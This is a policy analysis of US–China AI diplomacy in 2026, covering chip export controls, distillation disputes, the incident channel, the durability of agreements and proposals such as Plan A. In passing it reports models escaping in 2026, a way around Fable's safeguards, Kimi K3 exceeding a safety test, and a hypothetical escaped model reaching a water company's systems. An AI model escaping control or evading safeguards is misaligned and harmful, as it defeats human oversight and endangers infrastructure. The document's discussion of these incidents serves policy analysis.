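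Some American arguments reinforce this suspicion. McGuire wants tighter controls to widen the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24, so that Beijing would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on America's, and he adds that "China would have little leverage in these negotiations". According to Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a May policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. That may be right, but a Chinese official who reads it will notice that some Americans regard holding China back as a safety measure in itself.

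### The shocks of 2026

| Date | What Washington did | What happened to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Preparations continued, and by 22 July the two sides were planning to meet in September |
| 21 July | Threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that copied American models' outputs | Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the talks took place on the weekend of 19–20 September |
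| 16 November | Restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres | Beijing threatened countermeasures again, but Trump and Xi met on 19 November; it is unclear whether officials held that month's promised AI exchange |
| 23 November | Blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six other firms | No reported effect by early December |

The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government didn't publish the order.

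Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government had lifted the limits on both models, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US users. Because the order applied to all foreigners, Beijing had no special grievance, which may be why the planned talks were unaffected.

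The July dispute was about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and the developer needs only an account with the other company. American suspicions grew that month after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading closed models. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

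China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July that such threats were "typical acts of AI hegemony". It pointed out that leading Chinese and American models had been released close together, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). That is a reasonable defence against the charge of copying a model released the same month, but a developer could also have spent a year copying older models. The quarrel didn't stop plans for the talks. The day after Bessent's threat, AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that five people familiar with the plans expected the meeting to go ahead.

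The November rule closed a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings.

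The Commerce Department issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Bessent runs the Treasury, so the department leading the AI talks also helped write the restriction that Beijing was protesting.

A week later, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, but did not say any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). None of the seven is based in China, which gave Beijing less reason to respond.

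None of these disputes is known to have stopped a meeting, but the year's three summits and a trade truce gave both governments reasons for restraint. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022, which may better indicate how a dispute could affect meetings between officials when no summit is coming up.

### Whether to link chips and safety

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip controls off the agenda of the AI talks, but they disagree about what the talks are for. McGuire hopes for an eventual agreement that limits both countries' AI, and thinks Beijing will accept one only if China is far behind. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to exchange methods, which doesn't require either side to have leverage.

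McGuire was right that Washington could tighten controls and still talk about safety. His larger claim, that more pressure would make Beijing accept limits, has not been tested. The controls had large gaps until at least mid-November, and no agreement between the two governments under Trump limits what either may build. If pressure led Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat, it might instead put more effort into stealing models or building them in secret. McGuire expects superior American AI to help detect cheating, but a wider lead would not by itself reveal a hidden data centre.

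Industry analyst Paul Triolo makes a related objection to Anthropic's memo, arguing that publicly describing Chinese progress as a product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Such descriptions haven't stopped the talks so far, but they could make Chinese experts less willing to speak openly.

Better evidence supports MacCarthy and Schonander's approach of keeping AI risk and chip controls apart. The US proposal for the incident channel left out chip controls, and Beijing accepted the channel within a week. But Bessent handles both subjects, so a Chinese negotiator could easily raise chips with him anyway.

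Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after a new rule, so the presidents can meet without a quiet period. A quiet period may still affect what a meeting achieves. The September summit produced closely matching AI texts, while Shenzhen produced no joint text on AI. However, September wasn't entirely calm either, and a state visit gives officials more time to prepare an agreement than an hour on the sidelines of another summit.

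Xiao's suggestion would be hard for Washington to follow. The November rule came after reports that Commerce had failed to stop chip smuggling, so officials were under pressure at home to act. Trump also often threatens or takes action against Chinese technology before meeting Xi, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times. He may see the timing that Xiao objects to as leverage.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. He points out that the controls didn't prevent China from building powerful AI. But Beijing could break the pact at any time, and Washington couldn't easily recall the chips it had already sold. The pact would also be very vulnerable to the next dispute, because if China agreed to test its models in return for chips, it would have a reason to stop testing as soon as Washington revoked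 a licence.

### How exposed each measure is

A chip dispute can make a joint measure illegal, give one government a reason to suspend it, or make it look like part of the dispute.

| Exposure | Measure | What would have to cross the border | How a dispute could damage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Human control of nuclear launches; a ban on unapproved self-copying | Nothing | Hardly at all, because breaking the promise would endanger the government that broke it |
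| Low | Each side's protection of its own models' weights; published safety research | Nothing, or papers that anyone can read | Hardly at all, because each side benefits from its own work |
| Moderate | Incident channel | Times, internet addresses and short messages | Either government could stop answering |
| Moderate | AI Dialogue, reviews after incidents, exchange of test methods | Officials and documents | Either government could cancel a meeting |
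| High | Joint tests of closed models; exchange of full results | Access to a model, or its answers | Export orders could end access, and the exchange could look like copying |
| High | Joint research with visiting scientists; a shared computing cluster | People, unpublished code or computing power | Visa and export rules could block it |
| High | Limits on publishing model weights | Nothing | Beijing could see the limit as containment |
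| High | Chip registries and location checks | Records of where chips are | The same tools could enforce export controls |

The incident channel needs no restricted technology, but suspending it is a convenient way to protest because doing so causes no immediate harm unless there is an accident. Beijing does have one good reason to keep the channel open. The intrusions disclosed in 2026 all involved American models, so refusing notices would mainly cut China off from warnings about American accidents. Regular messages would also help keep the channel open, because officials would notice sooner what they had lost by suspending it.

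An exchange of test methods is also easy to cancel, but less would be lost than if a joint test were cancelled. The joint test would end, whereas after an exchange each country's testers could continue their own work and use whatever they had already learned.

Suppose American and Chinese testers had been comparing methods on Fable 5 on 12 June. When the order arrived, at 5:21 on Saturday morning in Beijing, the Chinese team would have lost access. The Americans would have lost it too if they were using the public product, because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Neither team would have done anything wrong, and the order had nothing to do with their project. If both teams had been using a downloaded copy of an old open-weight model, they could have continued.

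The distillation dispute also complicates joint testing, because safety testing can look much like copying to the model's owner. Both involve sending the model thousands of varied, difficult questions and saving the answers. Full test results could also serve as training data. Sharing only the scores would make an accusation of theft much less plausible.

Moving joint work to a third country would not remove all these obstacles. Scientists building a large shared computing cluster in Singapore would need a US licence to import the advanced chips, and the operator might need another to let Chinese companies use them heavily. A small experiment would probably stay below the licensing threshold for computing power.

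Limits on publishing model weights do not depend on access to chips or visas, but they would fall mainly on Chinese companies. Each new chip restriction therefore makes it harder for a Chinese official to argue at home that such limits are really aimed at terrorists.

Chip registries and location checks are the most awkward case because a limit on training might depend on them. A registry that showed inspectors where China's chips were would also show US officials which ones had been smuggled. Chinese companies would have good reason to fear that a safety inspection would get their supplier blacklisted, as Megaspeed was. Tighter export controls could also make verification harder by pushing China to use more domestically made chips, which Washington cannot trace through American sellers' records.

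## Whether understandings outlast a US administration

A joint measure could end when the US officials running it leave office, even if it survives every dispute over chips. The first official US–China talks on AI were held in Geneva in May 2024, and there was no second round for more than two years. The change of president in January 2025 was part of the reason, but the talks had already stalled.

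### What each side wanted in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to the AI talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The summit's other two major agreements were to restore military contacts and to stop exports of fentanyl ingredients, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

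The Americans wanted to keep talking about AI risk while the two countries competed. They also complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested against US restrictions, according to the Chinese account translated by Geopolitechs. China-US Focus reports that the Chinese delegates tried to get limits on technology transfers reversed.

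Beijing had other motives too. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China expected to gain insight and influence from such discussions, and to look like a responsible power.

### Which delegation lacked experts

Most American accounts, including those of McGuire, Singer and MacCarthy and Schonander, say it was the Chinese one.

Asia Society disagrees, saying that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council ran the channel. These accounts partly describe the same people, since MacCarthy and Schonander call the team that Chhabra and Center led "technical experts".

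The official lists of participants don't settle the matter, because neither government said whether anyone who tests AI models attended. China did not send only diplomats, and the American team included the Commerce Department, which already had an institute for testing models (now CAISI). "Technical" probably means different things in these accounts. A longtime technology policy official is an expert compared with a diplomat, but not compared with someone who tests models for a living. The Americans may well have come better prepared to discuss extreme risks, without either side bringing people who could compare test methods in detail.

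### Why there was no second meeting

Asia Society says that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's position at the State Department survived the change of administration. It mainly blames staffing, because the channel did not belong to any institution with both technical skill and authority over frontier models. That is plausible, since probably nobody was responsible for arranging another meeting once Center's post was gone.

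The two sides did not hold a second session in the eight months Biden remained in office after the Geneva meeting. Neither government's account of that meeting gives a date for another. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test would be whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, warned that AI talks could not be fully separated from the wider relationship. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

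The two governments could still agree on AI when their presidents met, as they did in Lima in November 2024. But they failed to make the Geneva talks routine before the American officials left office. The Trump administration held its first AI talks with China 20 months after Trump returned to office.

### Treaties, executive agreements and statements

A US president can make an understanding with China in three legal forms.

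| Form | What it takes to make | What it takes to abandon | An example that Trump abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Approval by two-thirds of the senators present | In practice, the president's decision and any notice period in the text | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, in 2019 |
| Executive agreement | The president's own authority, or a majority in both houses of Congress | Usually the president's decision and any notice period | The Paris climate agreement, twice |
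| Non-binding statement | The word of the president or an authorised official | Nothing, since a successor can just stop acting on it | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in 2018 |

Even a treaty gives limited protection against withdrawal by a later president. Members of Congress sued President Carter for ending the US defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he needed Congress's consent. Presidents have since withdrawn the US from several treaties.

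Under US arms control law, the president needs a treaty or authorisation from Congress to bind the country to a militarily significant limit on its forces or weapons. This rule might cover a binding pledge on autonomous weapons, but it would not cover the incident channel.

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress executive agreements. Since September 2023, the law has also covered non-binding documents that could significantly affect US foreign policy, or that the leaders of the Senate and House foreign affairs committees ask about in writing. The State Department must report these to Congress every month and publish most of them, but the law exempts non-binding arrangements that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority.

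The AI understandings of 2024 and 2026 are all informal, which is the weakest kind. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and there was still none after the two governments published their separate lists of outcomes. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is weaker than the others because it exists only in Bessent's description.

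It is unclear whether the administration has to report any of the 2026 understandings to Congress. The AI passages from September could affect foreign policy significantly, but there is no single signed text to send. A written agreement on the incident channel would be easier to report. Reporting it would leave a public copy, so congressional staff could later ask what happened to the agreement, but it would not bind the next president.

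### What happened to five earlier understandings

| Understanding | Form | Changes of US president since | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science agreement, 1979 | Executive agreement | Eight | Lapsed in August 2024; renewed that December in a narrower form, until 2029 |
| Maritime consultations, 1998 | Executive agreement | Five | Still meeting in May 2026, after interruptions |
| Agreement on commercial hacking, 2015 | Non-binding statement | Three | Reaffirmed in 2017; US officials accused China of breaking it in 2018 |
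| Geneva talks, 2024 | Nothing signed | One | Never met again |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Non-binding statement | One | Neither government appears to have withdrawn it |

Five cases can't prove what makes an understanding last, especially since the older ones began when relations were improving, but they suggest some explanations.

The maritime consultations have a fixed yearly meeting and two defence ministries responsible for them, and most of the American officers who prepare for them keep their jobs when the president changes. The talks also cost little, and neither military has to give up a ship or a patrol.

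The science agreement had even broader support, because many agencies had their own projects under it to protect. Its weakness was that it expired unless both governments renewed it, and in 2024 they missed the deadline. The current version expires in 2029, a few months into the next presidency.

The 2015 agreement on hacking shows that regular meetings aren't enough to keep an understanding effective. It came with a high-level dialogue, which met three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration replaced that dialogue with its own, reaffirmed the 2015 terms there in October 2017, and does not appear to have held another session. The commitment formally outlasted the change of president, but it had little effect once relations worsened.

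The Lima statement has no office or meetings, yet in mid-2026 Asia Society still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It lasted because it required nothing new of either government. A promise not to do something can last for years without attention if neither side wants to do it, but a channel needs people to keep scheduling meetings and answering messages. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel both need this work, which makes them more like the Geneva talks than the Lima statement.

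### China's interruptions

China's leadership changes much less often than America's. Xi has dealt with Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, and Zhuang Rongwen has run the Cyberspace Administration since 2018, according to Asia Society. A new American team in 2029 could face Chinese officials who remember what went wrong in Geneva. But the Communist Party is due to hold a congress in late 2027, and some of the senior officials now involved will probably retire around then.

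The larger problem is that Beijing stops talks to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact over Taiwan, including the maritime consultations and talks on climate change and drugs. It did something similar with the arms control talks in July 2024. Biden was president both times, so an arrangement that could survive any American election might still stop over Taiwan.

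Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the leadership withdraws its approval, those participants will have to stop, even if they find the talks useful.

A suspended channel is easier to restart than one that has lapsed. When the maritime consultations resumed in 2024, the two militaries still had their 1998 agreement and knew whom to call. Reviving the AI talks took a new agreement between presidents, and the two sides didn't meet until four months after it.

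### The arrangements of 2026 in January 2029

The current arrangements depend heavily on Trump, Xi and Bessent. Trump cannot run again, and Bessent will probably leave with him, if not earlier. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a part in the talks.

The understandings on trade have a firmer institutional base than those on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a trade council among the results of the economic talks, and the White House said its Board of Trade began work the same week, according to CBS News. On AI, the governments announced a dialogue and a channel without naming an office to run either.

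CAISI, the obvious source of technical staff, has had unstable leadership even under one president. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. A Chinese counterpart who had prepared to work with Burns would have had to start again with his replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

The first months of a presidency are the riskiest. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model escapes in February 2029 and reaches an American water company's systems. Beijing sends a warning to the Treasury official who handled the channel under Bessent, but that official left on 20 January, and the Senate has not yet confirmed a successor. The warning could sit unread while the water company's engineers conclude that China is attacking. A permanent duty office would avoid this. The State Department's Nuclear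 Risk Reduction Center has handled messages with Moscow since 1988, through every change of president. Its record strongly supports Elmgren and Koh's proposal to model the American end of the incident channel on the center.

A new president may well keep talking to China about AI. Biden started the official talks, and Trump eventually resumed them even though he disliked much of what Biden did. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries' need to manage risks would grow as the technology advanced, and his successor will probably agree.

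But another 20-month gap could be dangerous, given how much better AI models became at hacking in the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

### What could anchor them sooner

Asia Society expects it to take at least one to two years to build a layered system of technical exchanges, political oversight and confidence-building measures. If work starts at the September summit, the system would be finished between September 2027 and September 2028 at the earliest, leaving little time before the presidential election in November 2028.

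The easiest step is to name the offices at each end of the incident channel and staff them with career officials. This doesn't require a vote in Congress and could happen within weeks.

The two governments could then put the channel into a short executive agreement that renews automatically. The US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 renews for three years at a time unless one side gives six months' written notice. With a similar clause, the channel would continue by default under a new president, who would have to give advance notice to end it. A treaty would add little protection, and seeking the required two-thirds vote in the Senate could cause the whole arrangement to fail.

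The AI Dialogue needs scheduled meetings. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said before the November round that one meaningful result would be to turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue", according to China Daily. The two sides could agree before the 2028 election to meet in spring 2029, so that the new administration would have to cancel a meeting rather than arrange one. Meanwhile, experts could start with what Chan calls "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents using public information. Officials below cabinet rank could do this regularly, and would then have an established practice to defend when their bosses changed.

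Congress could help by requiring and funding a permanent American office. It has already written support for human control of nuclear weapons into a defence law, and that law applies whatever a president thinks of the Lima statement. A law on the incident channel would be harder to pass because many members see Chinese AI as a threat. Members might also add conditions that Beijing would reject, such as a duty to hand over details of Chinese models. A request only for staff to receive and send warnings would be safer, since Americans need them whatever they think of China.

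A new president may also want to rename the talks, as Trump did with Obama's cyber dialogue. The two governments already use different names for them, so the new president could change the US name without renegotiating anything.

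## Proposals that were overrated

Permanent offices and renewal clauses can keep an agreement in force under a new president, but the US and Chinese governments have to reach one first. Since 2023, people have predicted or recommended agreements far larger than any the two governments have accepted.

A proposal was overrated if people rated its chances or benefits much higher than the evidence at the time or later events justified. A good idea can therefore be overrated, while an unlikely one isn't if the people proposing it admit that it is unlikely.

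### The ban on military AI that never came

On 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi met in California, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to make a "landmark agreement". Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

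Xi and Biden announced only talks on AI in 2023. The White House account has one sentence on the subject, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address AI's risks "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) also mentioned only the talks. The Carnegie Endowment called the result a "modest deliverable".

Other observers had predicted this. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he "would be shocked" by a pledge. He had heard of a possible working group, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about technology controls. Semafor's headline, *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, proved correct.

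There was good evidence against a ban on autonomous weapons, much of it in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding restriction, and US law arguably prevented Biden from making one without Congress. The US had even removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI because some potential signatories were not ready for it. China tended to call a weapon autonomous only if nobody could supervise it or switch it off, so a ban using that definition would have allowed almost any drone that either military might want.

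The sources may have mistaken an American aim for a settled deal. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to discuss limiting AI in nuclear command and control. The Lima pledge a year later covered only the narrowest part of that subject, and there is still no written commitment on drones.

### An inspection agency for AI

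In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could examine AI systems, demand audits and restrict how companies released their models. It would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power.

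An international inspection agency was attractive because independent inspectors would check compliance, so neither the US nor China would have to take the other's word. Frontier AI also seemed fairly easy to inspect, since it needed large data centres that use a lot of electricity. The agency didn't need full powers from the start, because companies could adopt some of its rules voluntarily and individual countries could then make them law.

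Some of those early steps have happened. China requires companies to register and test models, and the Trump administration has a nominally voluntary pre-release review, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). But each system is accountable to its own government. In July, Beijing launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as China's response to Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains. Neither is an inspectorate that both countries have joined.

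An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would need the strongest powers to accept inspection, beginning with the United States and China. The IAEA never met that condition. Its most thorough inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and the agency does not inspect their arsenals.

*U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, suggests that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might become a model for AI within two or three years. That treaty mainly stops additional countries from getting the bomb. An AI version might help Washington and Beijing keep powerful models from others, but it would do little to restrain the two of them.

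The agency that Altman and colleagues proposed was overrated as something to negotiate in the next few years. They gave no date for creating it, so the proposal isn't a failed forecast.

### A shared laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money and scientists from many countries and publishes its results. A version for AI would bring frontier development together in a single international institution. Altman and colleagues raised a related possibility. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* summarises it as government projects through which AI leaders would coordinate their work.

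In principle, a joint laboratory could do more than an inspectorate because it could end the race between the two countries. If American and Chinese scientists built the same model together, neither country would fall behind by stopping for a safety test, and each would know what the other could do.

A CERN-style joint AI lab would work only if its members were content to share what they produce. Physicists at CERN share their discoveries easily because a new particle gives no member a better product or weapon, but a frontier model could give both. Private companies also own the leading models. Asia Society points out that governments either built every earlier technology of this importance or nurtured it in its early stages. The two governments would now have to take over their best companies or start well behind them.

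Washington would also have to give Chinese scientists access to restricted chips. In 2024 the two governments took AI development out of their science agreement, which amounts to a clear refusal of the proposal.

### A cap or pause on training

Two detailed plans would have the United States and China limit AI training together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, that would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research until AI development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's AI applications in the meantime.

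The other plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had previously co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which uncontrolled AI ends in disaster. Under Plan A:

1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move nearly all the chips to data centres that the other side can audit.
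3. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
4. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's newer chips. For example, the United States might build data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so that an attack on one would kill nobody and be less likely to start a war.

The last step addresses a weakness of pauses. Chip factories keep working during a pause, so if the deal failed, both countries would resume the race with far more computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off for this reason, and could use up the political will for another attempt.

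Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says China might agree because its government has similar fears about losing control and, being behind, would be better off with an enforced tie. The planners also argue that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. They expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

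The 98.5% looks optimistic, since it would leave only some 300,000 chips missing, against the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expected.

But the plan has a larger problem than missing chips. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that checking compliance doesn't settle which country stays ahead. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, but Washington is likely to reject those terms. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even if both countries feared the same catastrophe, they might not find a division of power that both would sign.

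Anyone who treats a training cap as a likely result of the current AI Dialogue is overrating its chances. Kokotajlo and his co-authors haven't overrated the chances of Plan A. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he says they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if it happened, he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

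### How much to ask of the AI Dialogue

People who have negotiated with China expect less from joint AI measures than people who work on AI safety do. Before the September summit, Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked 13 experts to rate the value and feasibility of 12 possible topics. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogue.

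Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The survey is a small one of Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, and it includes no former Chinese officials. Years of fruitless meetings may have made the former officials too pessimistic, but they have the most experience of how such talks fail.

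Published advice on the AI Dialogue differs in a similar way. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes the most modest positive programme.

| | What the talks should do now | What might come later |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Discuss safety only, while Washington tightens chip controls | Limits on both countries' AI, once China is much further behind |
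| Triolo | Set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines | He does not expect arms control |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange methods for finding and reducing technical risks, without negotiating | Perhaps red lines and release limits, after trust has grown |
| Sheehan | Help each country improve its own safety work and understand the other's | Binding agreements, as a bonus |

MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as though he wanted the coming talks to produce limits on both countries' AI, but he wanted Trump to go to Beijing to create the conditions for a later agreement. In his own article, McGuire calls an effective agreement "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating.

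The main disagreement is over how China behaves when it is behind. McGuire expects a wider gap to make Beijing accept limits, while Plan A says the present gap may be enough. Kimmel expects the opposite, because China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. The nuclear record supports Kimmel's view. McGuire himself notes that Beijing has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and it did so while its arsenal was far smaller.

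In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's proposal for an incident channel and red lines on frontier AI was too ambitious. Two months later the governments agreed to create the channel, but they still have no red lines. According to China Daily, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic.

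### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present. Each government can still make its own AI safer, and has reason to, because an accident would hurt its own country whatever the other did. The most important decisions will therefore be made within each country, and talks between the two should help each side make better ones.

He doesn't think the two sides need to adopt the same safety rules. Even the best scientists don't yet know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so it matters more that both countries get better at making it safe. They could warn each other about new threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and unofficial dialogue could cover the rest.

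The two countries could learn from each other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have spent four years registering models, testing them and revising technical standards without dramatically slowing innovation. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how the Chinese system works, though he wouldn't copy its rules, many of which conflict with American ideas of free speech.

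Sheehan would share a safety method that also makes models more capable if the safety benefit is much larger than the capability gain. For example, he would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If a technical exchange looked too risky, the experts could discuss general approaches instead.

The talks would also show each side what the other was doing. Without that knowledge, leaders tend to assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race, which gives them a reason to do the same. Sheehan thinks that over several meetings it often becomes obvious whether the other side has studied the problem and worked on safeguards, so the Americans wouldn't have to rely on a Chinese official's word that his government takes a risk "very seriously". The meetings give the Americans some confidence in the other side's understanding, if not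 in its intentions. Together with an analysis of China's interests, this helps them predict what Beijing will do.

He would not offer China chips in exchange for safety measures, because a government that acts only to win a concession is unlikely to do the work properly. If a concession is all Chinese officials want, he says, the Americans should walk away.

This is a persuasive case for talking, but its argument about judging the other side is weaker. A well-briefed official could describe excellent tests that few companies run, and an expert who understands the danger may have no influence over the people who decide whether to release a model. Sheehan concedes that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and that the whole approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

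### Whether modest measures are overrated too

Parallel action doesn't work for steps that each country would take only if the other did. Slowing down AI development is one example, and Bessent raised this problem when he objected that China wouldn't pause. Better testing methods don't solve it, because the two countries could share them and still race as fast as before.

The Center for American Progress made a related criticism before the September talks. It thought the American suggestion that laboratories police themselves was inadequate after that summer's escapes, and it wanted the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Anyone who expects the incident channel or an exchange of tests to slow the race is overrating them, though their supporters mostly don't claim they would.

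Defenders of the large designs also argue that a serious incident could quickly make them possible. McGuire notes that the US and the Soviet Union had achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but signed the hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, nine months after it. He doesn't want to wait for an AI equivalent, since it might be catastrophic. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

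The Cuban missile crisis is a precedent for something more modest than a training cap. The 1963 agreements did not cap either country's arsenal, and the first limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972. The test ban also built on a 1958 meeting in Geneva, where American and Soviet scientists studied how to detect nuclear explosions.

Asia Society doubts that AI will have a "Trinity Moment", a single shock like the first atomic test in 1945, because so many companies are developing the technology for so many uses. The incidents of 2026 seem to support this view. In one, according to the German Marshall Fund, the Chinese model Kimi K3 exceeded the limits of a safety test. Mythos helped restart the talks, and the summer's escapes strengthened the case for an incident channel, but no incident has led the two governments to limit development.

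Opinion in the industry moved much further. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress, though neither adopted a formal pause. Elon Musk also supported slower development. The leading companies had seemed likely to fight a training cap in 2023, but by September 2026 several of their chiefs were asking for something close to one.

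Trump rejected the idea, writing on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", the German Marshall Fund reports. Beijing's position was less clear. In one post, the state broadcaster demanded equal rules for American companies and also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The summits that followed produced no agreement on pacing. The shift has made a cap easier to propose, but Trump, who would have to sign it, remains unpersuaded, and it is still unclear which country would stay ahead.

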